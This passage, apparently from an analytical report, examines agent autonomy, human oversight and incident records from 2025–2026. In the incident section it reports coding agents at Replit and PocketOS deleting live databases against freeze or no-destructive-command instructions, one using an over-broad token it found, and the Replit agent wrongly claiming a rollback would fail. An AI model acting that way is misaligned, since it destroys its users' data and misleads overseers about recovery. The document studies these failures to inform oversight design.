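| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Many of the thefts were probably security tests, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. A score of 2.2 seems low for trading that can lose its owner's money in seconds. Claude assigned the scores by general judgement, without fixed criteria for each level, so they are more useful for comparing actions than for deciding whether any one is safe. The researchers also left out groups with too few calls or customers, so a single company's unusual and dangerous agent would not appear.

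Nearly 50% of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

The 73% figure is an upper bound on human involvement. When Anthropic's researchers checked Claude's classifications, it was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, the text might include a customer's message only because an agent was sorting complaints. Being involved "in some way" is also much less than approving the action. However, some customers may review an agent's work later, in systems that Anthropic can't see.

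The 0.8% is a share of a very large number of tool calls. A million calls would include 8,000 irreversible ones. The study didn't measure errors, but if we assume the agent got 1% of these irreversible calls wrong, it would make 80 mistakes that nobody could undo. If people checked 73% of the irreversible actions in advance and caught four-fifths of the mistakes among them, 33 would still get through. The total can grow even as the share falls. With ten times as many calls, half the share of irreversible ones and the same error rate, the agent would make 400 such mistakes instead of 80.

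Counting by tool call also makes irreversible actions look rarer than counting by task would. A coding agent may read and edit files a hundred times before it does anything that affects the outside world. The refund agent makes three calls in a typical case, and one of them sends an email that it can't take back. The average includes both agents, but the coding agent makes up far more of it. If none of the software calls were irreversible, the rate among all other calls would be about 1.6%. A shop would learn more from the share of its own refund cases that include an irreversible step, which is probably close to 100%.

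Agents seem to be moving into higher-stakes work. Anthropic found that two kinds of automated work at least doubled their share of API traffic between November 2025 and February 2026. One was sales, including researching potential customers and drafting unsolicited emails to them. The other was monitoring markets and proposing investments. Much of this work only produces drafts and suggestions, but having an agent also send the emails it drafts is a small technical step. Automation as a whole fell as a share of API traffic over the same period, so the growth was in particular uses and not a general move to unsupervised work.

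### Who makes the decisions

The length of a turn does not show whether the user or the agent made the important choices. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) therefore examined the decisions made in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. It classified decisions about what to do, which approach to take and when the work was finished as planning, and decisions about which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run as execution.

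On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. This fits the approval figures, since users rejected plans much more often than commands. The division is less reassuring when most of the risk is in the execution. For example, a user may decide to free up disk space and let the agent choose which files to delete. The agent's choice can do far more damage, but the measure counts both decisions equally.

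Each prompt led to about ten actions on average. The average was about eight when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. About 2% of sessions averaged more than 100 actions per prompt, and one in 2,300 averaged more than 500.

People who knew the subject got more work from each prompt. A model rated users' expertise from what they asked for and how they corrected the agent. A typical novice prompt led to about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert one. Novices reached "verified success", which required firm evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people with intermediate or greater expertise. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. The longest chains of actions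 therefore seem to go mostly to people who are better able to direct them, which is somewhat reassuring about how users grant autonomy.

The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over the seven months. Better models may have left fewer faults to fix, but people were also using Claude Code for more kinds of work. Data analysis and writing rose from about 10% to 20% of sessions. The number of repair sessions could well have risen too. If total use only doubled, 33 repair sessions out of 100 would become 38 out of 200.

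The other large increase was in operating software, which includes deploying, configuring and monitoring it. This work grew from 14% to 21% of sessions. An error in a live system can affect every customer at once, whereas one in unreleased code just takes some time to fix. The stakes of the average task may therefore have risen, even if the agent makes fewer mistakes.

The product that people use also affects how much they delegate. For its June 2026 Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, Anthropic rated how much Claude decided on its own, on a scale of 1 to 5. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, the rating was higher in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork, and the average difference was 0.37 points. About two-thirds of that difference came from people delegating more when doing the same kind of task, and the rest came from differences in what they made.

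The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Claude Code users choose the most capable models more often, but a gap of 0.26 points remained among sessions that used Sonnet, a mid-range model. This supports the view that autonomy depends on the deployment as well as the model. However, the gap may come partly from the users, because people who write blog posts with a coding tool are probably already used to delegating.

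### Evidence from other companies

OpenAI's data show the same move towards larger tasks. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed use of Codex, whose weekly active users increased more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. A model estimated how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who made at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026.

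That measure counts a user's largest request of the month, so it would rise if people simply used Codex more. If one request in 100 is that large, someone who makes 10 requests has about a 10% chance of including one, and someone who makes 30 has a 26% chance. Heavier use alone seems unlikely to explain the increase, because each user would have had to make about 14 times as many requests. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) advises treating the estimated times as "directional rather than exact". The estimates also cover what people asked for, whether or not Codex succeeded.

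The differences between groups of users are much larger than the changes over a few months. The table shows figures from Johnston and colleagues for June 2026.

| | Individual accounts | Business accounts | OpenAI's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users of ChatGPT or Codex who used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
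| Codex users who used a skill (reusable instructions) that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

OpenAI's staff and customers could use the same product, so the model's ability can't explain most of these differences. But the staff have no usage limits, get training and share tips about what works. The gap is some of the best evidence for an overhang, at least in how much work people give to agents. It doesn't show that customers could safely use agents the same way, because OpenAI's employees know the product unusually well and the study didn't compare error rates.

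On a typical day in June, the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours, and the top 1% had it running for at least about 71 hours, the equivalent of three agents working around the clock. Someone who supervises 71 hours of work in an eight-hour day has less than seven minutes for each hour. Anthropic's staff are in a similar position. In August, agents there worked six hours for every hour employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026).

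OpenAI reports that about 20% of Codex users do office work other than programming, and that this group is growing more than three times as fast as developers. The reports, spreadsheets and contracts these users produce don't come with tests, so a reviewer has to find the mistakes by reading.

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, has compared its search assistant with its agent, Computer. The economic model in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* by Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) assumes that delegating to an agent takes more effort at the start but less for each additional piece of work. Under that assumption, delegation is worthwhile mainly for larger tasks, where errors can also build up most. The researchers matched 10,000 pairs of sessions with nearly identical requests, according to a summary on the blog The Daily Pac (2026). About 23% of requests to Computer were for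 a type of task that the same users had never brought to the search assistant. Agents may therefore add new work, with new chances for error, as well as replace steps people used to do.

Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) covers office work much more broadly, drawing on trillions of anonymised signals from the company's software. The number of agents in use among Microsoft's customers grew 15-fold in a year, according to Claw Times. But the number of agents is a poor guide to their autonomy, since one might answer questions about holiday leave from a fixed document while another changes customers' accounts.

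*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), by a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute, provides the best evidence that doesn't depend on one AI company's records. Stein catalogued 177,436 agent tools that developers published using the MCP standard between November 2024 and February 2026. The study separates tools that only read or analyse data from "action" tools, which change something outside the model, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total tool use over those 16 months.

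This is a large change in what agents can do, and it is consistent with Anthropic's 0.8% figure because most file edits are reversible. Software development is the largest category here too, with 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. The catalogue covers only public tools, so it would leave out a bank's private connector to its payment system, which may carry higher stakes than thousands of public connectors.

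### What the companies can't see

Nearly all the other figures come from companies analysing their own products. The Next Web criticised the Codex study for this, noting that OpenAI has a financial incentive to promote what it is measuring. Anthropic has a similar interest in finding that its customers could safely give agents more autonomy. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that a few AI companies hold most of the data and that their published analyses often answer questions the companies chose themselves. It let three outside research groups design studies of Claude usage and analyse the results, but Anthropic still collected the data.

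Privacy rules also limit how the data can be checked. Anthropic's researchers don't read customers' conversations, so a model classifies them, and a consistent error in that model can affect every figure. The June study also left out sessions that other software starts automatically, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Those sessions probably include some of the most autonomous uses of Claude Code, since they may involve no person.

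Even complete records of what an agent did would often not show what its errors cost. For example, a shop that discovers a mistaken refund weeks later has no reason to report it to the company that made the model.

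## What surveys and interviews show about agents in organisations

Surveys and interviews can show why developers made an agent stop after six steps, while usage records can show only that it stopped. In 2025, most teams with working agents deliberately limited the agents' autonomy because they had few other ways to make them reliable. Studies from 2026 describe companies that delegate far more to agents and struggle to check the results. All of this evidence depends on who agreed to answer, and much of it comes from companies that sell agents.

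### Why teams limited autonomy on purpose

*Measuring Agents in Production* has the most technical detail. Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and ran an online survey, which drew 306 responses from people who build agents. The main results cover only the 86 respondents who said their system was in a pilot or in production. Every question was optional, so some results rest on far fewer answers.

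Sixteen of the 20 teams used structured workflows. One of their agents prepares requests for medical insurers to approve a treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in a closed-off environment where automatic checks tested its changes before they reached live systems.

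In the survey, 68% of agents took fewer than 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Sixty people answered this question, so sampling error alone could move the 68% by about 12 points either way. A low step count doesn't prove close supervision. The refund agent finishes a typical case in three tool calls, so it could count among the most restricted agents even if the shop's staff rarely checked its work.

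The interviews are better evidence that the limits were deliberate. Teams said they restricted the number of steps because the problems were complex, an agent's plan could vary between runs, and more steps meant more delay. Varying plans make testing especially hard. If the same request can lead to five different sequences of actions, a team that has tested one of them knows little about the other four.

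Most teams also had no easy way to tell whether an agent was right. Fifteen of the 20 had no set of test cases with known answers, and relied on users' feedback and comparisons between versions. Without tests like those for code, the developers of the insurance agent may learn of a mistake only after it has cost money or delayed a patient's approval. Because this feedback is slow, a team can't easily find out whether an agent can take 20 steps as safely as five, so it keeps a person in the process.

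Of the 31 people who answered a survey question on evaluation, 23 (74%) said that people checked their agent's output. They could give several answers, so this doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that 74% of teams "depend primarily on human evaluation". About half used a second model as a judge, and most of those also had people check. In some of the case studies, an expert reviewed the answers that the judge scored low, and people checked a random sample of the rest.

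Teams also limited the harm that agents' errors could cause. One agent that investigates outages writes reports for engineers but can't change the live system. Another has only the permissions of the employee who is using it. In the survey, 52% of the agents mainly served the company's own staff. Two-thirds of respondents could accept a response that took minutes or longer, so many of these systems also allowed time for a human check.

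The data predate the models of 2026. Teams that named their models were using Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, all older than the models with METR's longest time horizons, so agents probably take more steps now. Teams may still have the same reasons to limit agents, at least where checking the agents' work is still slow. Switching to a better model can also create work by breaking prompts and tests that a team built around the old one. One team kept running old models alongside their replacements for this reason.

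Pan and colleagues think human oversight could last as "a deliberate design principle" and not just a stopgap. Their evidence can't show whether it will, because every team they analysed had built its agent for the models of 2025. They also recruited many participants through their professional networks, and most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas. Some of the researchers work at IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and the funders include Google, Amazon and SAP. Still, a company that sells agents would have little reason to promote the finding that most agents are simple and closely supervised.

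### What adoption surveys count

All 306 respondents to Pan and colleagues' survey were building agents, but only 28% reported a pilot or a production system. Nearly all of them might have said yes if asked whether their organisations were "using agents".

Anthropic and the research firm Material surveyed more than 500 technical leaders about AI agents. Anthropic published the survey in December 2025 and introduced it in *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026*. *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, which contains the full results, found that 57% of respondents used agents for workflows with several stages and 16% used them for processes that cross teams or run from end to end. Neither figure measures autonomy, because an employee may still approve every stage.

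Anthropic also reports that 80% of responding organisations said they had a measurable return from agents. A return is hard to measure without something to compare it with, and in Pan and colleagues' survey, only 39% of teams had compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the work.

Official surveys have better samples but broader questions. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. Its definition includes older technologies such as speech recognition, so the share using agents must have been lower. In August 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat asked much more narrowly whether agents could change live systems after passing automated checks, with no human review. The results are in Plumb (2026), *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production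 changes*.

| Source | Who answered | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurostat | EU businesses with at least ten employees, 2025 | Use of any AI technology | 20% |
| Pan and colleagues | 306 people building agents, 2025 | An agent in a pilot or in production | 28% |
| Anthropic, which sells agents | Over 500 technical leaders, 2025 | Agents in multi-stage workflows | 57% |
| Anthropic | The same leaders | Agents in cross-team or end-to-end processes | 16% |
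| Plumb, for VentureBeat | 140 readers and panel members, August 2026 | Some low-risk agents may change live systems without human review | 27% |

The shares don't contradict one another, because they come from different questions put to different groups. Companies whose technical leaders agree to take a survey about agents are more likely than other businesses to have agents. The last row, which describes what an agent may do without a person involved, is the most useful for judging risk, but it has the smallest sample.

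### A fall in trust from July to August 2026

VentureBeat's July survey had asked the same question. Among organisations with autonomous agents, the share that already allowed unreviewed changes to live systems, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

The 19-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance. About 118 of the 140 August respondents had autonomous agents, so the 56% has a margin of error of about nine points. Even if July's sample had been half that size, chance alone would rarely have produced a difference of more than 15 points between the two months.

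The known difference between the two samples doesn't explain the drop either. People with the final say on buying AI made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August. This should have pushed August's figure up, because in July they were more likely than other respondents to allow or plan unreviewed changes. Among these buyers, the share allowing or planning such changes fell from 88% in July to 61% in August.

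However, each survey had its own self-selected group of VentureBeat readers and panel members, and the groups may have differed in other ways. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, which suggests that they did, because companies rarely adopt new software that fast. Plumb interprets the two changes as companies using automated evaluation more but trusting it less as the only check. A different mix of companies would explain both changes more simply.

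The share of respondents who expected human review to be the reliability investment that would grow most barely changed, from 31% in July to 30% in August. A real return to human approval would presumably have raised that number, but two surveys a month apart can't establish a trend. Also in August, Anthropic stopped asking Claude Code users by default to approve individual actions.

VentureBeat also found that, among organisations that test their AI systems before release, 61% reported at least one agent or other LLM feature that passed and then failed in front of customers within the past year. This is a share of organisations, not of releases, so a company with one bad release in a thousand counts the same as one with dozens.

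### Agents at 58 companies

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. The researchers chose the companies for range, from hedge funds and law firms to manufacturers and trucking companies, according to Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026). Its proportions therefore describe these companies, not the economy as a whole.

Two-thirds of the companies in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. One company deployed an agent to check documents against its approval rules, then cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. That leaves far fewer people to notice if the agent misapplies a rule.

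Another company decided it did not need junior analysts because its executives could query databases themselves with AI. Neely objects that juniors learn what to question in such results by writing and defending the queries. A company that skips this stage may save money now but later have too few people who can check an agent's analysis. One law firm instead has its junior lawyers review AI drafts with senior ones so that they still develop judgement, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026).

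When AI saved one employee time, it sometimes made work for another. Interviewees complained of "Claude grenades", long AI-generated texts that a few enthusiasts passed on to colleagues. At one firm, an employee sent the IT team seven pages of instructions. At another, the chief investment officer found that an AI-generated financial forecast used outdated assumptions. Such a text takes seconds to generate but can take a quarter of an hour to understand, so a company that counts only the sender's saved time will overstate the gain.

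Managers may also hear too little about the gains. An executive at one company found that employees wouldn't say how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to use the ten hours a week it freed up to walk their dogs. Leaders may therefore be answering survey questions about returns they can't see.

Anthropic has an interest in showing that its customers benefit, and it interviewed only companies that use Claude, not those that had tried it and given up. Neely calls the result "a signal rather than a census". The complaints are probably more trustworthy than the reported benefits, since neither Anthropic nor its customers had much reason to exaggerate problems. But the interviews don't measure how often the agents were wrong before or after a company reorganised its work around them.

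### Human attention as a bottleneck

Anthropic's study of its own staff measured the extra checking. For the study, Wilmers and colleagues combined personnel records, usage data, calendars and staff surveys with 17 interviews, according to Wallstreetcn. Anthropic's agents first worked more total hours than its employees in March 2026. In August, agents that employees directed interactively worked six hours for every employee hour. That figure excludes agents that ran entirely on their own.

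An agent hour isn't equivalent to an hour of human work, so the ratio doesn't mean that agents did six-sevenths of the work. It is more useful as a measure of how much activity each employee has to supervise.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. This can happen even when the person never stops working. Suppose an employee runs five agents, and each works for two minutes and then needs two minutes of the employee's attention. Getting round all five takes ten minutes, so each agent works for two minutes in every ten and waits on the employee for the other eight.

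Two agents would keep this employee as busy as five do and produce as much, because one would work while the employee dealt with the other. The remaining three only lengthen the queue. A faster model wouldn't help, since the employee would still get through 30 requests an hour. Output rises only if the employee spends less time on each request, either because the agent makes fewer mistakes or because the employee checks less carefully. It is impossible to tell which from the records alone.

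Some of the 80% may have a more ordinary cause, such as people leaving sessions open during meetings. Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs almost nothing, unlike an idle employee. Attention limits how much the agents produce, but the company loses only if the extra output would have been worth having. A manager who treats all waiting as waste has an incentive to remove the checks that cause it.

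How employees used their time is better evidence of the burden. The share of their interactive sessions devoted to managing agents, for example by building tools to monitor them, rose from 10% to 22%. (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, reports this as 22% of employees' time, but the figure is a share of sessions, not of the working day.) The median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Anthropic tripled in size over that year, which would have added meetings anyway, but meeting time also rose by 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone.

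Engineers submitted five times as many code changes per person as they had six months earlier. If total review time had stayed the same, each change would have received a fifth as much time. The study also followed individual employees and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, which is stronger evidence of a gain than a comparison between keen and reluctant users. Neither result shows how many changes contained errors.

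Researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the study's motives because Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market. A report that agents work six times as many hours as staff is also good advertising for the agents. Few other workplaces resemble Anthropic, which acknowledged in an earlier study that its engineers have early access to new tools and work in a relatively stable field. The bottleneck may therefore reach other companies later or in a milder form. But it results from how agents work, so any company that runs many agents per employee is likely to encounter it.

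### How developers economise on oversight

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes how developers choose what to skip when they can't check everything. It draws on hour-long interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers used agents daily. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, because developers elsewhere were reluctant to discuss confidential work.

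The developers mostly oversaw the agent before and after it ran. Beforehand, they wrote standing instructions and listed actions the agent must never take, then worked out a plan with it. They split large tasks into small pieces they could test separately. One developer learned "as a hard lesson" not to go completely hands-off, after an agent made a technical decision in one part of a project and contradicted it hours later in another.

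The developers interviewed rarely watched an agent while it worked. Most never deliberately read its reasoning, and those who did only glanced at it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that small tasks finished too quickly to be worth watching. Correcting an agent partway through was also unreliable, so one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. These findings give little support to Anthropic's view that experienced Claude Code users monitor the actions they no longer approve. But the interviews took place a year before auto mode became the default, and people may have more reason to watch longer tasks.

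Reviewing finished work was the most common form of oversight, and it was tiring because somebody else's code takes longer to read than one's own. After each correction, developers felt they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else. A mistake therefore requires at least two reviews, one to find it and one to check the repair.

The developers read the agent's code more carefully when the stakes were higher. One, whose code had to fit into a larger system, read and approved every line. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype that only had to work in a demonstration.

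To save time, developers assumed that the code was correct if the tests passed, and that the agent had followed its plan if the plan looked good. Both assumptions can be wrong. Bun's rewrite passed its tests despite containing new faults, and Kimi-k2.5 often followed the right steps but made the wrong tool calls.

Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. The study included only seventeen people, so it can't show how common each oversight habit is. But the participants were experienced programmers at well-resourced companies, so people with less experience and no tests to run are unlikely to check more thoroughly.

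### Why pilots stall

*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally and colleagues, 2025) covers generative AI tools for particular business tasks, not only agents. In that study, 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put a tool into production, so about a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded. The study is the source of the often-repeated claim that 95% of AI pilots fail, but most of that 95% are organisations that never ran a pilot.

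Companies and consultants commonly name four things that get an agent past the pilot: checking that takes little effort, documented processes, clean data and a clear owner. None of the studies above followed pilots from the start to compare those that stalled with those that continued. Pan and colleagues' main results, for example, cover only systems that had already reached at least a pilot. The case for each factor therefore rests on interviews and reasoning about costs.

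**Cheap checking** has the strongest support. Suppose a person needs h minutes to do a piece of work and v minutes to check the agent's version, and has to redo a share e of the results. The agent saves time only if

v + e × h < h, which is the same as v/h < 1 − e

An agent saves time only if the time to check its work, as a share of the time to do the task by hand, is lower than its accuracy. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time and a person redoes the rest. If a refund takes five minutes to handle and one to check, the average falls from five minutes to two. If a contract summary takes 30 minutes to write and 25 to check against the contract, the average rises from 30 minutes to 31. Neither average accounts for mistakes that the checker misses.

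The condition stays the same if the agent redoes the work itself, as long as a person reviews each attempt in full. This helps explain why coding agents spread first, since tests make v small. It also explains why a company can be tempted to check less when a pilot is failing, which makes the savings look better but lets more errors through.

Somebody has to write down the steps of a structured workflow before an agent can follow them. Pan and colleagues found that teams mostly adapted existing processes. Where the rules aren't written down, employees who know them have to explain them. Faisal reports that some experts at the 58 companies resisted, and that management's attempts to automate their work made them worry about their jobs and about surveillance. A pilot can therefore stall because the people who know the process have good reason not to explain it.

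The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found that agents left out requirements that seemed obvious to them, such as security or ease of maintenance, unless the developers spelled them out. One developer called each project's file of standing instructions "the most important asset".

The evidence for **clean data** is more indirect. Five of Pan and colleagues' 20 teams had more trouble with correctness as tasks became more complex, especially when the agent had to combine different kinds of data. Five teams, including some of the same ones, also found that old systems and their security rules restricted what the agent could do or where they could use it. In the simulated computer shop, three models went wrong because of a single space in a manufacturer's name. A pilot can avoid such problems by using a small set of tidy records, but an agent in production has to work with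 whatever is in the database.

A pilot usually has an enthusiastic team that watches it closely. In production, an agent needs **a clear owner** who retests it after each change of model and can switch it off. Ownership is often unclear when employees build their own tools. *Working with AI* could classify about 100 pieces of AI-built software, and 80% of them automated tasks that people had done by hand. Huxiu describes a quality inspector at a chemical plant who had never programmed but built a program to monitor filtration rates, and who learned from Claude that it was written in Python. The inspector may be the only person who knows the program exists, and may not be able to repair it if it starts to give wrong readings.

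The operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruitment dashboard the same way, but dropped the idea after working out the cost. That may have been the right decision, even though it would count as a failed project in an adoption survey.

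## What incident reports show about the cost of errors

Incident reports describe what happened after an agent made a mistake, which tests, usage records and surveys mostly leave out. In the best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, the damage depended more on what the agent had permission to access and whether anyone could restore what it destroyed than on how bad its decision was. The reports can't be used to work out how often such mistakes happen, because almost nobody counts the runs where nothing goes wrong.

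### A chatbot's wrong answer

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page with Air Canada's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets to fly from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for the lower fare within a week, and later learned from the airline's staff that the chatbot's answer was wrong.

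After months of emails, Moffatt brought a small claim in British Columbia. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

The chatbot could only produce text, so its mistake cost nothing until Moffatt bought the tickets. It may have misled other customers, since Air Canada didn't note the need for a correction until February 2023, but the tribunal's decision concerns only Moffatt. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and in 2022 the chatbot may not have used an LLM. An agent that made the same mistake about the policy but had a payment tool would have paid the refunds itself, and customers would have had no reason to complain.

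### Separating the agent's errors from other faults

Once an agent can act, a failure can come from its own mistakes, from faults in the software around it, or from both. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, classify failures by where the main responsibility lies. A failed tool call is "agentic" if the agent made up one of the inputs, "non-agentic" if the request was valid but the outside service was down, and "mixed" if the service returned a garbled result and the agent used it without checking.

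Li and colleagues applied this to 1,196 failures that developers had described on GitHub up to mid-2025. They classified 618 as agentic, 568 as non-agentic and 10 as mixed. The most common type was a failure in an outside tool or its interface (315 cases), followed by the agent misusing a tool (178). A second person judged responsibility for a sample of 150 failures and agreed fairly well with the original judgements (0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

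So the agent was not the main cause of nearly half of these failures. The true share may be smaller, because a broken connection produces an error message that developers can report, while a bad decision may go unnoticed. Very few failures were classified as mixed, partly because Li and colleagues split each discussion into single faults before classifying them, so a chain of three faults would count as three failures. Most of the incidents below would be mixed if each counted as one event.

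### Replit: a live database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing a Replit coding agent that could change the live database as well as the code. The project was under a "code and action freeze", and the agent had instructions not to proceed without approval. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent nevertheless ran commands that wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

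When Lemkin questioned the agent, it called the deletion a catastrophic failure and wrote that it had panicked. It also told him that the rollback function, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway. The wrong advice could easily have done more harm than the deletion, because someone who trusted it might have spent weeks rebuilding the database by hand.

The known harm was therefore small: some lost time, bad publicity, and a refund that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised Lemkin, according to NDTV. The agent had more autonomy in practice than its instructions allowed, but its access to production data did more to increase the harm. Masad wrote that an agent working in development should never have been able to delete production data, and Replit began automatically separating development and production databases. With that separation,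 an agent that ignored the freeze would have damaged only a test copy.

### PocketOS: a deletion in nine seconds

A similar mistake in April 2026 did more harm. PocketOS supplies software to car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing. The agent ran into a mismatch in its login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume that held the company's live data. According to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026), the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

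Railway, the cloud company that hosted the data, confirmed most of this in Abdelwahab's post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token, a kind of password for software, in a file on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the PocketOS account. Railway also offered tokens limited to one project, but Abdelwahab concedes that the product didn't make clear which kind to choose.

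Railway kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours in case customers changed their minds, but the API the agent used deleted them immediately, with no undo. PocketOS could no longer see its backups either, so it began rebuilding what it could by hand. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports over 30 hours of disruption, during which some rental businesses could hardly operate. Railway eventually recovered all the data.

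Crane blamed Railway more than the model. He objected that one command could erase a volume and its backups without any confirmation, as TechSpot reported in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. Other people blamed Crane for giving an agent such important work, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. These explanations are compatible. The agent chose a destructive fix that nobody had requested, the token let the agent apply it to live data, and the mistake led to an outage because there was no way to undo it.

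The lack of an undo probably added most to the damage. A person monitoring the agent could not have stopped a deletion that took nine seconds, so only a check before the command or a delay after it would have helped. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to every deletion, so the same mistake would now cause a much shorter outage, even if the model were no more reliable.

### Amazon and Kiro: a disputed cause

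In mid-December 2025, customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, lost access to Cost Explorer, which shows them what they are spending. The Financial Times later reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, deal with a problem on its own. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The agent had an operator's permissions, and no second person had to review its changes.

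The Financial Times relied on four unnamed sources. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes one of them describing both this interruption and another one as "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon rejected this account and blamed the interruption on "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, rather than AI. It said the problem affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It argued that the same misconfigured role could have caused trouble with any developer tool or a manual change. Amazon also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", though The Decoder reports that Amazon said the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service.

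Amazon's explanation covers how the agent could delete a working system, but not why it would choose to. Li and colleagues' rules would class this as a mixed failure, because it combines a bad choice by the agent with a bad permission. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to emphasise the permission. But its point about manual changes is fair, because a careless engineer with the same role could have done the same damage.

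Access contributed most to the damage according to Amazon, while autonomy did according to the Financial Times. Amazon's response suggests that both mattered, since it now requires a colleague's review before anyone gets access to production systems, along with other safeguards. The damage stayed small mainly because customers lose little when they can't see a spending chart for 13 hours. The same permission on a storage service could have stopped thousands of businesses from operating.

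### A television season and a failed backup

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*, weeks before its premiere. The newspaper's sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to a server. The broadcaster, TV4, denied that an agent was responsible (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*).

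Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, quotes TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, who blamed the "human factor" and said this was not an "AI agent that acted independently". Landymore notes that this doesn't quite rule out a role for AI. A person might, for example, have approved a deletion that an AI tool proposed.

Whether a person or an agent deleted the files, the backup had failed. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reports that the raw footage survived, but the producers had to edit the whole season again, and TV4 postponed the premiere from 22 November to 2027. With a working backup, the producers would only have had to restore some files. The case may not be an agent incident, but a list built from the original headlines would have included it.

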